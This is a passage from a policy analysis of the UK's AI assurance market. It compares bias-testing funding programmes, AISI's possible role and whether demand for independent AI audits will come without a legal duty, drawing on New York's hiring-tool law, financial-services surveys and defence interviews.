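The UK had already paid for work on new bias tests before it announced the fund. In 2024, DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. DSIT asked them to combine statistics with an understanding of what fairness means in society, and to work with regulators. That was sensible, because choosing between the two metrics for the CV tool is partly a legal question.

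Singapore took a different approach by pairing assurance providers with organisations that were already using generative AI applications. Its AI Verify Foundation launched this programme, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in February 2025 to turn what the participants learned about technical testing into common practice.

| | Fairness Innovation Challenge | Global AI Assurance Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An idea for a new bias test | An AI application already in use |
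| What participants get | A grant | A partner to test with |
| Subject | Bias in four sectors | Technical testing of generative AI |
| Intended result | New methods that anyone can use | Shared norms for testing |
| Main weakness | A new method may not suit real products | Organisations with bad systems may not volunteer |

The British challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are publicly available, so other auditors can try them and look for faults. But the roadmap doesn't show that the new methods find more bias than the old ones, or that auditors use them. It describes the purpose of Singapore's pilot but gives no findings, so it doesn't establish which country's design works better.

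Singapore's design seems better suited to giving testers access, because a tester with a willing partner can see how the application works in practice and which data exist. The British design is better for problems that no existing test can solve, because pairing a tester with a partner only helps if there is already a method for them to use.

A future round of the British fund could combine the two by paying two teams to test the same product separately, using the same written method, and publishing the difference between their results. If each team received the average Fairness Innovation Challenge grant, £500,000 would cover two products, each tested by two teams. The study would be small, but it would provide direct evidence of whether AI audits are repeatable. The government has said it may use the fund to pilot assurance alongside new AI in its AI Adoption Hubs, which could supply the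 products.

### Whether AISI should support assurance firms

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose a bigger role for AISI, which mostly studies the security risks of the most advanced models. They suggest two ways AISI could help British assurance firms become trusted suppliers.

The first is to develop Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating AI, into the industry's standard tool. Several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use it. New firms would save the cost of building their own software and find it easier to hire people who know the tool. Auditors who use the same software can also repeat each other's tests more easily.

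Relying on one tool carries a risk, however. If Inspect miscounted some answers, every laboratory that used it could get the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Auditors would need to repeat at least some tests with different software.

The second suggestion concerns government contracts. AISI would help write requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. UKAS would approve the firms that met them, and public bodies could choose among those firms. The approval might also help them win private customers. Ministers have shown some interest in the general idea. In June 2026, an MP asked about independent security testing of AI that the public sector buys. A minister replied, without committing to anything, that the government was considering more assurance of specific products, with requirements matched to how critical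 the supplier is (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri overstate AISI's contribution to the industry. They credit the ecosystem around AISI and the 2023 AI summit with creating 12,500 jobs, but that is Frontier's count for the entire assurance market, including AI developers. They also date the roadmap's forecast of nearly £20 billion to 2030 instead of 2035. Their case for Inspect doesn't depend on either figure.

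The more serious objection, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri raise themselves, is that AISI could take on too much. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. AISI had just over 100 researchers in January, and it pays less than private companies. Moving ten of them to support assurance firms would take about a tenth of the team away from other work. The Budget money will help, but AISI would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the firms it was trying to support.

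Cavanaugh and Camilleri reply that AISI would have more capacity if it put less emphasis on testing models before release. This seems a poor trade, at least while developers still give AISI access, because few private firms can do such testing, while other public bodies can help assurance firms. NPL's contract already requires it to help companies develop and check new assurance products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think no other public body is better placed than AISI to anchor the industry, but that is doubtful for ordinary software such as the CV tool, where the hard questions are about sampling and fairness.

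A narrower version of the proposal would cost AISI less. AISI could maintain Inspect and advise on requirements for the most sensitive systems, such as those in power stations, while NPL handled training, product development and comparisons between laboratories. A firm that audits CV-screening tools would gain little from those requirements, but it could use Inspect for free to test a tool built on a language model, and ask NPL how many CVs the test needs.

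## Whether demand will come without a legal duty

The UK government's roadmap relies on an unstated assumption that organisations will buy independent AI assurance even though no law requires them to. The government's separate plan to raise demand, an online platform, would inform buyers but not oblige them to buy anything.

The evidence so far doesn't favour the idea that demand will come without a legal duty. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that most firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important bought-in AI. A legal duty doesn't guarantee demand either. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but researchers who looked for published audits found very few.

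### Why organisations might buy it anyway

An employer has good reasons to check its CV-screening tool even if no law requires an audit. A biased tool turns away good candidates and exposes the employer to discrimination claims. If enough employers ask for evidence before they buy, the supplier has to produce it or lose sales. Investors and insurers can apply the same pressure, and techUK says both already do.

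There is a precedent in software. Many cloud companies pay accountants to examine their security controls and write a SOC 2 report. No law requires one, but business customers ask to see it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a more general argument in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their products cheaply, buyers will suspect any seller that stays silent. Suppose five suppliers sell CV tools, and the gaps between the tools' pass rates for men and women are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percentage points. Employers know these figures but not which tool has which gap, so they expect a 5-point gap from each.

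1. The supplier with the 1-point gap publishes an audit to stand out. The other four tools have an average gap of 6 points, so employers now expect that from them.
2. The supplier with the 3-point gap looks worse than it is, so it publishes too. The average for the remaining three is 7.
3. The suppliers with gaps of 5 and 7 points publish in turn for the same reason.
4. Only one supplier is still silent, and employers can work out that its gap is 9 points.

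Employers eventually learn all five gaps without a legal duty to publish. If audits are expensive, the process stops before every supplier has published, but employers still think badly of those that haven't.

The argument fails if buyers don't react when a supplier publishes no audit. Suppose employers keep assuming a gap of 5 points for any tool without a published audit. The suppliers with gaps of 1 and 3 points still publish, but the other three gain nothing by publishing, and the worst two look better than they are. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people were often not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Buyers of AI may make the same mistake. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that some may assume someone has already assured every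 system they buy.

### The case for a legal duty

One argument for a legal duty to audit and publish the results is that employers may otherwise choose not to look for bias, because finding it could help rejected applicants sue.

A legal duty could also make demand steadier, because a company can easily postpone a voluntary audit when money is short. Karner and colleagues found that outside firms have little incentive to develop assurance services for defence if they don't know whether a project will outlast its pilot. An assurance firm that can count on yearly audits can afford to hire and train people. And if every supplier must pay for an audit, none can undercut its rivals by skipping it.

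However, a legal duty can lead companies to buy the cheapest report that satisfies it, as happened in Gujarat. A British law would also have to define an AI audit before experts have agreed on the methods, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies.

Both sides can accept most of these points. They differ mainly over whether buyers will voluntarily ask for evidence and distrust suppliers who have none.

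### What financial firms rely on

Banks and insurers should be among the best customers for independent assurance. They have money and expertise, and Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA has told them they can't outsource responsibility to technology vendors. If demand will come without a legal duty, it should appear in this sector.

The Bank of England and the FCA published their survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version. The table uses figures from Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

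| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 39% |
| Highly important ("high-materiality") AI systems that come from third parties | 53% |
| Firms that rely on vendor assurance and contracts for those important third-party systems | 81% |
| Firms that rely on deep technical understanding of the AI they built themselves | 77% |
| Firms that rely on deep technical understanding of the AI they bought | 24% |

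Firms buy more than half of their most important AI, and they understand the AI they buy much less well than the AI they build. For the important systems, most firms rely on what the supplier tells them and on being able to enforce the contract if that information is wrong.

The 81% doesn't rule out independent checks of these systems. A supplier's assurances can include a certificate from an outside firm, and a bank may also run its own tests. Legal 500 warns that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Large firms also dominate some of the figures, since ten respondents had 62% of the high-materiality systems. Even so, the survey suggests that voluntary demand for independent checks isn't strong.

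Weak bargaining power may be part of the explanation. Three companies account for 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing providers, and three account for 54% of those with AI model providers. A mid-sized bank can't easily threaten to drop one of these companies for refusing to admit an auditor. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights among the terms that now get more attention in negotiations, but a right to audit provides little assurance until somebody uses it. In April 2026, after engaging with around 140 firms, the FCA said it was a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

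The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants at three roundtables with financial firms in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance specific to AI. Firms would bear the cost of such rules, so their view is better evidence of what they want than of whether existing checks are adequate. Several also said that their traditional way of validating models couldn't continue in its current form as generative AI spreads. That might eventually lead them to hire third-party assurers.

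### What drives and blocks purchases in defence

Karner and colleagues looked more closely at why organisations do or don't buy assurance. They held 15 interviews with people from government and industry between August and October 2025, covering defence, national security and policing. They also reviewed official guidance and public information about the market.

The interviewees had strong reasons to want assurance. Mistakes can kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, and commanders hope that reliable AI will give them an advantage over adversaries. Buyers also wanted help distinguishing what a system can do from marketing claims about it.

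Organisations that wanted assurance didn't always hire someone else to provide it. One intelligence organisation does nearly all its checks in-house and uses outside tools only for a few specialist tests. It built its expertise before there was much of a market. The police asked the National Physical Laboratory to test facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Organisations looked outside mainly when they lacked skills or money, or when they wanted an independent opinion. Some interviewees thought outsiders would be cheaper, at least in the short term.

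Internal policy also created demand. Interviewees said the Ministry of Defence's own rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, helped to anchor discussions about assurance, though they wanted more detail. Such rules bind an organisation's staff without any new law. A large employer could similarly require its recruitment department to obtain an audit before buying a CV tool.

Attitudes were one obstacle. One interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued delivery more. Others distrusted outside firms or had to exclude those without security clearance. Money was also short, and much of the funding for autonomous systems in defence will not arrive until 2027.

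Buyers struggled to judge the quality of assurance firms, partly because nobody certifies them, and often adapted their own processes instead. This supports the government's approach, because better credentials might increase demand as well as quality. But credentials would not remove the other obstacles, and an organisation that can do the work itself may still prefer to.

The study is small, and secrecy makes defence an unusual market. Still, the British state is an awkward example for its own policy, because it hopes companies will hire independent assessors while some of its most experienced users of AI mostly check their own systems.

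### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has made bias audits a legal duty for employers who use almost exactly the product in the running example. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

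The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. If the CV tool passes 30% of men and 22.5% of women, the ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss bias against disabled applicants.

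For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for this information on employers' websites, much as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The audit figure is under 5%, but it isn't a compliance rate, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem.

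The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

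The penalties may have been large enough to deter violations. A fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately, so a persistent offender could in theory owe more than $500,000 a year. But an employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to worry about fines. It may worry more that publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue.

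Complaints were unlikely to be enough, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them or that an audit should exist. A British version of the law could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it claims an exemption, to explain why. A regulator could then check a sample of the declarations. This would be a small burden on employers, and it would make clear whether an employer that discloses no audit doesn't use such software, claims an exemption or has failed to comply.

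New York's experience shows that a legal duty achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them and officials rarely check, so it is poor evidence against compulsory audits in general. Under Gujarat's law, factories did buy the audits, but the auditors often reported falsely. An effective duty would have to ensure both that companies get audited and that auditors report truthfully.

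### A shared certificate for financial services

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on 14 July 2026, proposes a middle course. The industry would set up a voluntary scheme in which a qualified outside assessor examines an AI supplier against agreed standards in areas such as transparency, cyber security, reliability and data protection. A supplier that met the standards would receive a certificate to show to any bank or insurer that wanted to use its product. The plan compares this with SOC 2.

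The main benefit is less repetition. As an invented example, suppose 40 banks use the same AI model and each spends £50,000 checking it, or £2 million in total. If one shared assessment costs £300,000 and each bank then spends £15,000 checking its own use of the model, the total falls to £900,000. The scheme could still help assurance firms, because if the banks had been doing the checks with their own staff, the £300,000 would be new business for an outside assessor.

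The scheme could also give customers more bargaining power. A large AI developer might refuse to let in one bank's auditor but agree to a single assessment that satisfies 40 customers.

Demand depends largely on whether regulators accept the certificate. The plan says they "may" treat it as evidence of basic due diligence, and each firm would stay responsible for managing the risks of using the model. A bank that still had to complete all the existing paperwork would save nothing and have no reason to ask suppliers for a certificate.

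The examples of standards for the certificate don't include fairness, and an assessor could not easily test a general-purpose model for bias in lending without knowing how a bank planned to use it. The plan also doesn't specify who would pay the assessor. If suppliers do, the assessor would have the usual conflict of interest.

techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls the scheme one of the plan's most commercially significant recommendations. The plan itself gives it medium priority, while seven of its ten recommendations have high priority, and wants the standards "as soon as possible" without setting a date. Executives from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group helped to develop the plan, and their employers would benefit from cheaper checks. techUK expects the work to continue under the Burnham government.

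The plan also asks the Treasury and regulators to assess important AI providers for designation as "critical third parties" to the financial system, which would bring them under the supervision of financial regulators. The first designations, on 10 July 2026, covered Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle. Designation puts the legal duty on a few suppliers that hold the information, whereas New York put it on thousands of employers that mostly don't. It suits AI on which the whole financial system depends, but it would not be used for the maker of a CV tool.

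### Public contracts and critical infrastructure

Public bodies can create demand by refusing to buy AI that lacks independent evidence. The UK has done something similar in cyber security since 2014, requiring companies that bid for certain government contracts to hold a basic certificate called Cyber Essentials, which is optional for most other businesses. Ministers have so far only considered such a requirement for AI.

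One interviewee told Karner and colleagues how this might work in defence. The government would set the criteria and thresholds, contractors would show that their systems met them, and the government would validate the results itself or hire a third party to do so. A supplier would know in advance what to prove and would not choose who made the final check. But buyers need enough expertise to write good criteria, and Karner and colleagues found that many struggle even to describe what assurance they need.

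In December 2026, techUK proposed treating procurement as a form of governance for AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. Most operators buy their AI, so the purchase is a natural time to ask suppliers for evidence. techUK also wants suppliers to be able to reuse that evidence with other customers, and operators to keep monitoring systems after buying them.

techUK does not propose a general duty to buy audits. Its priorities for government and regulators are:

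- to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it
- to develop criteria for when decisions supported by AI need extra safeguards, and to include AI in existing systems for reporting incidents
- to publish shared expectations for AI assurance across the many regulators involved
- to train procurement staff and support flexible certification for practitioners

The shared expectations could matter most for demand. A water company answerable to its regulator may treat a published expectation almost like a rule, and assurance firms could design services to meet it. But a vague expectation would change little, and the regulators would have to agree on it first.

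Reusable evidence also has limits. Suppose a tool predicts electricity demand accurately for a network in southern England. A Scottish operator could reuse the assessment of the tool's cyber security, but it would need to test the tool's accuracy again because its customers and weather are different.

The table compares these routes from the point of view of a supplier.

| Route | Who would accept the evidence | What the supplier gains | Main weakness |
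|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales | Any customer that asks | An advantage over rivals without evidence | Many customers may not ask |
| Financial services scheme | Banks and insurers; perhaps their regulators | One assessment instead of dozens of questionnaires | Regulators haven't promised to accept it |
| Public contracts | The public body that is buying | The right to bid | Suppliers with only private customers can ignore it |
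| Critical infrastructure proposals | Operators and, if expectations are clear, their regulators | Evidence to reuse with other operators | Many regulators have to agree |
| A law like New York's | Employers, which need an audit to use the tool | Continued sales in the city | Employers can ignore the law if nobody checks |

The voluntary routes work best where a few large customers can act together. Employers that buy CV tools are numerous and mostly unconnected, so they would find this hard. Public employers could go first by requiring a bias audit in their own contracts for these tools, and suppliers could then show the same audit report to private customers.

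### UK legislation in December 2026

In early December 2026, the UK had no general AI law and no general duty to have AI independently checked. Before taking office in 2024, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government was still examining stronger legal protections. Even a law on those models would probably not cover ordinary hiring software.

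Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a much broader legal duty. Under the bill he introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, a new AI authority would accredit independent auditors, and businesses that develop or use AI would have to let them examine their systems. This would give assurance firms both customers and access to the systems they assess. But it was a private member's bill without the government's backing, and few such bills become law.

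The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill aims to protect essential services from attacks and failures. techUK welcomes it but says it is not the right law for governing AI. For AI that suppliers deliver as a digital service, techUK sees a chance to include good assurance practice in the detailed rules that will follow the bill.

Financial regulators aren't pressing for legislation either. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, as Legal 500 reports. Six days later the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI without proposing new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

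### Duties that already call for evidence

Existing law can create demand for assurance without mentioning it. Public bodies, for instance, must have due regard to equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition, because it had never tried to establish, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but said this did not release the police from their own duty. The police have since paid for independent tests, and the ruling may well be one reason.

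Other duties also require some knowledge of a supplier's AI.

| Duty | Who has it | Evidence about a supplier's AI | Must the checker be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Employers and service providers | Enough to defend a discrimination claim | No |
| Public sector equality duty | Public bodies | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the system is biased | No, though independent verification is one way to comply |
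| Data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | An impact assessment for high-risk uses; sufficient guarantees from suppliers that process the data | No |
| The FCA's rules on consumers and senior managers | Financial firms and their managers | Tests and monitoring of what happens to customers; reasonable steps to understand the risks | No |
| The Bank of England's expectations on model risk | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Proof that bought-in models meet the same validation standards as the bank's own | Yes, but it can be a separate team within the bank |

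None of these duties requires an organisation to hire an outside firm. An employer can comply with the Equality Act without an audit if its CV-screening tool happens to be fair, and most employers will only have to produce evidence if an applicant sues. The Act therefore gives employers only a weak incentive to buy an audit in advance.

Regulators could strengthen the incentive by explaining how much evidence is enough. JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* reports that MPs on the committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance and asked the FCA to state the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. If the FCA said that a supplier's own assurances were not enough for high-materiality AI, many of the 81% of firms that rely on vendor assurance and contracts would need stronger evidence. Some would build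 their own expertise and others would hire an assurance firm. Parliament would not have to pass a new law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, could give employers similar guidance on CV-screening tools.
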